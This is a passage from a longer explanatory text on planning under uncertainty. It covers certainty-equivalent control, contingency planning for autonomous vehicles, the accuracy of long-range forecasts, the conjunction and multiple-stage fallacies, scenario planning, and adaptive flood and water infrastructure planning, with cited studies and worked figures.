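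Certainty equivalence assumes that the agent knows how the system works. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the agent instead estimates the system from data and treats the estimate as exact, its performance falls short of optimal by at most a constant times ε², where ε is the error in the estimated model. An earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for model error, has a bound proportional to ε. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, the first bound shrinks as 1/N and the second only as 1/√N.

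A system described by one number, x, helps show why. Suppose the next x is ax + u plus noise, where u is the agent's action, and the agent wants to keep the average of x² as small as possible. The best action is u = −ax. If the agent's estimate of a is off by e, its action leaves a fraction e of x in place at every step, and the average of x² rises by a factor of 1/(1 − e²).

| Error in the estimate, e | Extra cost |
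|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 426% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small errors hardly matter, because the cost is nearly flat around the best action, but at an error of 1 the closed loop stops being stable. Mania and colleagues' guarantee also applies only when the model error is small enough, and it requires a much smaller error than the robust controller's does. They conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

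Dean and colleagues compared two upper bounds, which alone would not prove that the robust controller does worse. But they had already seen the same pattern in experiments, where the simple controller did better when the model was accurate. They had also tested a second robust controller that guaranteed only stability. With an accurate model, this guarantee didn't restrict the controller's choices, so it acted like the simple one. Protecting against instability, the one disastrous outcome, therefore reduced performance very little when instability was unlikely.

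Planning on averages can also be optimal outside this setting. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* gives conditions under which a plan that ignores randomness leads to the same actions as a full stochastic method. *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives similar conditions for linear problems with random requirements, and provides bounds on the values when the conditions fail.

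### One first move for several futures

A car often has to move before its planner knows what other people will do. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who is crossing to the right but has just looked back. One driver assumes the pedestrian will continue and prepares to pass on the left. Another stops and waits. An experienced driver slows a little, and can then pass on the left if the pedestrian continues, or brake and pass on the right if the pedestrian turns around.

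Their planner calculates a separate plan for each possible intention θ and minimises

Σ b(θ)J(θ),

where b(θ) is the probability of the intention and J(θ) is the cost of the plan for it. Each plan must be safe if its intention is the true one. All the plans must also share the same controls until a branching time, when the planner expects to know the intention. This is the non-anticipativity rule of stochastic programming. As in model predictive control, the car replans after every action, here with updated probabilities.

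How much the car hedges depends on when its plans branch. If they branch immediately, the car has to pick one plan and treat one intention as certain. If both intentions are equally likely, this puts it on a collision course half the time. If the plans never branch, a single plan has to suit both intentions, and the car brakes hard because either side of the road might be blocked. Branching too late can also make some of the plans impossible to carry out. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, calculate the longest feasible delay.

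Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching a crest that might hide a stationary vehicle. The car's target speed was 15 metres per second, and near the crest it could see only 15 metres ahead. Braking as hard as it could, at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, it would need 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11.3 metres per second before it knows whether anything is there.

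Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners. One ignored the possibility of a hidden vehicle and couldn't stop in time. The second also planned as if the road were clear, but had a safety filter that took over when a collision became possible. The filter did nothing for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not there was a vehicle. On a clear road, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third planner slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene, and the car could still stop if a vehicle appeared. They tested only this one road layout and reported speeds and accelerations but not overall success rates.

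The third planner combines two of the criteria above. It minimises the cost of the trip assuming no vehicle appears, but accepts only plans that avoid a collision in every case it considers. The general formula in Zheng and colleagues' review similarly allows the costs of the branches to be weighted by their probabilities, but requires the safety rules to hold in every branch, however unlikely.

People's intentions don't all become clear at once. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot passing two people who were crossing a road one after the other. Each person had two possible intentions, which gave four combinations. The older method branched the plan at a single time for both people. The new method let the plan branch when the first person's intention became clear and again when the second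 person's did.

For each branching time, the planner predicted how soon its observations would resolve the uncertainty under each possible combination, then used the latest of these times. This is a small hedge against expecting to know too soon. Both methods were tested on the same 100 randomly varied crossings, with starting positions, intentions and observation noise matched between them.

| Result | Crossings |
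|---|---|
| Both methods succeeded | 62 |
| Only the new method succeeded | 32 |
| Only the old method succeeded | 4 |
| Neither succeeded | 2 |

The success rate rose from 66% to 94% with the new method, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On the 62 crossings that both methods completed, the new method reduced the cost by 15% and sudden changes in the controls by 26%. It did better on safety, speed and comfort, so the old method's extra caution had provided no protection.

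Most failures occurred when the two people were close together and the robot had little time between them. Sometimes it had not prepared for the second person and stopped with no way past. In other cases, the calculation had not converged and the robot broke the safety limits. The new method took an average of 0.46 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.72 seconds for the old one. Each simulated step covered only 0.2 seconds, so even the new method would have been too slow for real-time use on the test computer.

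*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, and found a much smaller gain. The planner generates three possible first moves of four seconds each, and three possible continuations of each move. It scores every plan against all the continuations of its first move and averages the results. The table compares this with standard scoring on 1,118 traffic scenes in which other cars could react. Higher scores are better.

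| Scoring method | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 seconds ahead | 91.97 | 98.73 | 89.04 |
| Standard, 4 seconds ahead | 92.95 | 98.21 | 92.67 |
| Several futures, 8 seconds ahead | 93.13 | 98.26 | 94.28 |

Looking further ahead with the standard score made the driving worse overall, because the car braked early for distant events that might never happen. Scoring against several futures removed this disadvantage but was only 0.18 points better than looking four seconds ahead. Most of these scenes may be ordinary traffic, where hedging helps little. Zhong and colleagues also gave every future the same weight, however likely it was, and fixed the branching time at four seconds.

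The two tests also differ in where the planner's possible futures came from. Lechardoy and colleagues' planner had a list of the four combinations of intentions, which always included the true one. Zhong and colleagues' planner had to generate its own futures, and they note that it can fail when none of them is feasible. Zheng and colleagues point out that a plan with several branches guarantees safety only for the futures that its branches represent. If a cyclist does something outside those futures, a plan that is safe in every branch may still end in a collision.

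## Scenario planning and adaptive plans

Organisations also act on their own forecasts, often over much longer periods than robots or programs do. A city that builds a dam relies on forecasts of rainfall and demand up to a century ahead. It can't replan after every step as a driverless car does, because a finished dam is slow and expensive to change. How well the dam serves the city depends heavily on the accuracy of the first forecast and on how well the city prepared for it to be wrong.

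### How accuracy falls with distance

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old long-range forecasts are often hard to score. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power, and the 1997 group also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes. People counted as experts on a subject if their own work covered it.

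The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table also gives the score of a simple rule that assigns every case a probability equal to the share of cases in which a change occurred, a share nobody could have known in advance.

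| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status:** share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All the scores get worse over longer periods, but part of the decline has nothing to do with skill. More changes happen in 25 years than in five, and it is easier to score well when changes are rare. If a share b of the cases change, the rule scores b(1 − b), which rises as b approaches one half.

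Comparing the forecasters with the rule removes most of this effect. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. On nuclear status, the experts' error was still half the rule's after 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't.

The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The comparison between experts and non-experts also counts forecasts for the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate evidence, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts forecasting one to five years ahead had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader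 or policy and on economic indicators.

The forecasters also tended to increase their risk estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in any five years, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, over ten years and 41% over 25. When forecasters gave a five-year chance of 10% or more, their estimates for longer periods were usually lower than this calculation would give. An organisation that makes the same mistake will underestimate how likely something is to upset a long plan.

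### Why a detailed scenario feels likely

People who plan decades ahead often describe the future as a story in which one event leads to another. Each added event makes the whole story less likely, because A and B together can never be more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the combination more likely, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

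In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

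The suspension is hard to imagine without a reason, and an invasion provides one. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and adjust too little for the chance that the cause won't occur. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time, the chance of both is 0.4%, but the 40% comes to mind more easily.

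Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The second group may have thought of a danger the first group had overlooked. But people make the same error when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

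People make this error less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. When students estimated percentages for a similar question, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for one of its parts. The share fell to 25% when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, and to 11% when they also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

The same way of thinking makes plans look safer than they are. Each step may seem likely to succeed, but the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success regardless of the others, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%.

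### When multiplying the stages misleads

The 33% is correct only if success at one stage doesn't change the probability of success at the next. Otherwise, as in the diagnosis of the failed payments, each stage's probability has to be the probability of success given that the earlier stages succeeded.

Suppose a city plans a port in five stages and gives the first, planning permission, an 80% chance of success. A port that gets permission probably has political support, which also makes funding more likely. If the later stages have chances of 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, each assuming the earlier stages succeeded, the whole plan has a 58% chance.

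Early success can make later success more likely without causing it, as with the mix of easy and hard tasks in the section on failure rates. If half of such projects are well run and pass each stage 95% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 65% of the time, the average chance of passing a stage rises from 80% at the first to 90% among the projects that reach the fifth. Overall, 44% of the projects pass all five.

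Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, calls the neglect of such effects the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of passing each. When Trump had passed four, prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, while two more stages at 50% would have implied 25%. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. The mistake was to expect the last two stages to be just as hard for a candidate who had passed the first four.

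Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He recommends avoiding the method altogether.

Yudkowsky's examples also included Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of whether frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had allowed for the earlier stages and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time. Neither side compared staged estimates with direct ones over many questions. Their dispute is a weak reason to abandon staged estimates, though it is a good reason to check the probabilities at each stage.

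*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance will put the overall chance of disaster at 65%. If the true chance of each is 3%, the overall chance is 26%.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning is meant to keep a decision from depending on a single chain of forecasts. Planners write several accounts of the future and consider how each possible decision would turn out in each one. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that government agencies in the United States and France began using the method in the 1950s, and that the oil company Shell followed in the late 1960s. Shell's successful response to the 1973 oil crisis drew the attention of other companies.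 By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning.

A detailed scenario can expose a weakness in a plan even though the scenario almost certainly won't happen exactly as written. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was possible, but warned that people who used them mainly to estimate probabilities could be badly misled.

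Early experiments on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence gave opposite results. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and his students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting.

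*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

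Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students. At three American transport agencies, the experts judged real investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert gave an opinion before a one-day workshop, then spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random within each type of employer, and the afternoon comparing several.

At a seaport, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although 69% of their individual judgements had changed. The scenario assigned to each expert in the morning session influenced the direction of the changes. When an investment had done well in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. When it had done badly, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% for all. The assignment was random, so an expert's scenario was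 not evidence about which future was coming. One vivid scenario can therefore sway professionals, which is a good reason to use several.

Before and after the workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four ways of funding each type of infrastructure. The least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% of choices, while the two most flexible together rose from 20% to 34%. The study had no control group, and the questionnaire indicated which options were more flexible. The experts also didn't have to face the consequences of their advice.

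All these studies measured changes in judgement, and there is much less evidence that scenario planning improves organisations' results. Phadnis and colleagues cite only one study of company performance, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in 2001. It found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning. A better test would be difficult because the results of a 30-year investment depend on many other things and companies rarely publish their planning methods.

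Scenario planning could also make matters worse. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that an exercise focused on threats to the current strategy can reinforce that strategy if managers find no acceptable alternative. They may cope with the stress by playing down the threat.

### Testing a plan until it fails

Robust decision making replaces a few written scenarios with a large number of simulated ones. It aims to limit regret both from building too much and from being unprepared, as Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, explain. A simplified example shows the steps:

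1. **Propose a plan.** A town uses 80 units of water a year, and its reservoir can supply 100. The first plan is to build nothing.
2. **Test it in many futures.** Rainfall changes by between −30% and +30%, and demand grows by between 0% and 50%, both in steps of 10 percentage points. This gives 42 combinations. The reservoir's supply rises or falls in proportion to rainfall.
3. **Find where it fails.** The town runs short in 20 of the 42 futures. Without extra rain, growth in demand of 30% is always enough to cause a shortage.
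4. **Revise the plan and test it again.** A pipeline that supplies 20 units in any weather reduces the failures to nine. All nine combine less rain with growth in demand of at least 20%.
5. **Repeat** until the town can accept the remaining failures or can't afford to prevent them.

The futures need not be equally likely, so failing in 20 of 42 doesn't mean the first plan has a 48% chance of failing. The town considers probabilities only at the end, when it asks whether the nine remaining failures are likely enough to justify spending more. It also has to consider the 22 futures in which the reservoir alone was enough and the pipeline would be a waste.

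This order makes the town less dependent on a single forecast. But like the branching plans in the previous section, the test covers only the futures chosen for it, so it would miss a shortage caused by reservoir pollution.

### Tipping points and signposts

The revised plan still has to be chosen at the start. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a related method, lets planners postpone part of the decision. It uses tipping points, the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objective, and signposts, the measurements that planners watch to see whether a tipping point is near. For a town with a sea wall, the steps might be:

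1. **Find the tipping point of the present defences.** The wall is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres.
2. **List the actions that could follow,** such as a higher wall or a tidal barrier, and find their tipping points too.
3. **Map the possible sequences.** Some early choices rule out later ones. New houses right behind the wall, for instance, would leave no room to widen it.
4. **Choose a first action that keeps the useful sequences open.** The town maintains the wall and reserves the land behind it.
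5. **Choose the signposts** and the values at which to start the next action, allowing time to build.
6. **Keep measuring,** and switch when a signpost reaches its value.

Suppose a town's sea wall is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a higher wall takes 15 years to build. If the sea is rising by 5 millimetres a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 42.5 centimetres. The town doesn't need to know in advance which year that will be. But if the rise speeds up to 10 millimetres a year once work starts, the sea will reach the limit in seven and a half years, and the new wall will be finished seven and a half years too late. The town still depends on a forecast, but the forecast has to cover only 15 years instead of a century.

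Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods, has used an adaptive approach since 2012. The defences protect about 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviewing the signposts every five years and updating the whole plan every ten. The agency tracks measures including sea level, the condition of the defences, wildlife habitat and the number of people and buildings at risk.

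The Environment Agency has kept to this schedule so far. It published reviews in 2016 and 2021, and added a summary of the 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026. A local news report on the 2021 review gives an average sea-level rise in the estuary of 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, well above the baseline trend of 1.4 (Hatchwell, 2021).

The agency also changed the plan. The table shows some of the revisions listed in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

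| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for upgrading defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Deadline for deciding what will follow the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

The longer planning time may be as important as the earlier deadlines, because a signpost is little use if planners underestimate how long it takes to respond. Under the old allowance, the agency could have started planning the downstream upgrades in 2035 and finished between 2045 and 2050, although the work was due in 2040.

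Keeping options open also proved useful. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the barrier at its existing site or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that all the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept every one open. It also corrected an earlier projection of the tidal habitat that would be lost by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

The agency watched its signposts and revised its plan, but that doesn't yet show that it will act in time, because none of the upgrade deadlines has arrived. The agency attributes the earlier deadlines to its evidence in general, so it is unclear how much the faster rise in sea level contributed. Even a flexible plan will eventually require a long forecast. The agency has to choose the barrier's successor by 2040, 30 years before it needs to be in operation.

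### When flexibility is worth its price

The previous section showed how to calculate the value of keeping a choice open. Fletcher and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to a proposed dam near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models agree that the region will get warmer but disagree about whether it will get wetter or drier. The city could build a small dam holding 80 million cubic metres for $76.5 million, or a large one holding 120 million for $99.2 million. It could also build a small dam designed to be raised to the larger size later, but building and then raising it would cost more than building the large dam at once.

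The flexible dam, like the van's river road, is useful only if planners learn enough in time. Fletcher and colleagues therefore calculated in advance what planners would learn from each possible observation of the climate. They divided the century into 20-year periods and considered changes in rainfall from −30% to +30%. For each change, they gave more weight to the climate models that had predicted it well, then used the weighted models to forecast the next period. They then worked backwards from the last period to find the best decision in each possible climate, counting construction costs and the damage from water shortages.

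They tested the resulting policy in 1,000 simulated climates. With future costs discounted by 3% a year, it chose the flexible dam in 90% of them, and in about 90% of those cases it never raised the dam. A small dam that couldn't be raised did better than the large one in about 70% of the simulations, but in the other 30% shortages made it much more expensive.

Fletcher and colleagues also compared the dams without using probabilities. They took three possible climates for the end of the century, one dry, one moderate and one wet, and calculated each dam's regret, the extra cost compared with the best dam for that climate. The largest regret was $77 million for the small dam, in the dry climate, $19 million for the large dam, in the wet climate, and $4 million for the flexible dam.

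Without discounting, however, the policy chose the large dam in 80% of the simulations. Discounting favours flexibility because it makes later payments count for less. Raising the dam would cost $49.6 million, but at 3% a year, paying that in 40 years counts the same as paying about $15 million today. Without discounting, that cost and the damage from future shortages both count in full. The large dam also has 50% more capacity but costs only 30% more, so building the extra capacity at the start is fairly cheap.

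The result changed again when Fletcher and colleagues assumed that the city would need twice as much water. The river could not supply that much even in today's climate, so they added a desalination plant. A plant with a third more capacity would cost 27% more, so building it large at the start saves relatively little per unit of capacity. In over 80% of the simulations, the policy was to build a plant that the city could expand later, even without discounting.

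| Demand | Discount rate | Usual choice | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | Flexible dam | 90% |
| Low | None | Large dam | 80% |
| High | None | Large dam with a flexible desalination plant | Over 80% |

These savings are simulated, and the simulations use the same climate models as the policy. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of those models share components, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The researchers also assumed that planners would follow the policy exactly. When the time came to raise the dam, a real city might lack the money or find that people had built houses on the land.

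Planners elsewhere may be less able to narrow the range of outcomes they must prepare for. *Stress-testing development pathways under a changing climate*, a study of water, energy and food around Lake Malawi and the Shire River, reports that excluding the weakest climate models hardly narrowed the range of predicted effects. It suggests choosing options that perform acceptably in both wetter and drier conditions, and making contingency plans for extreme years.
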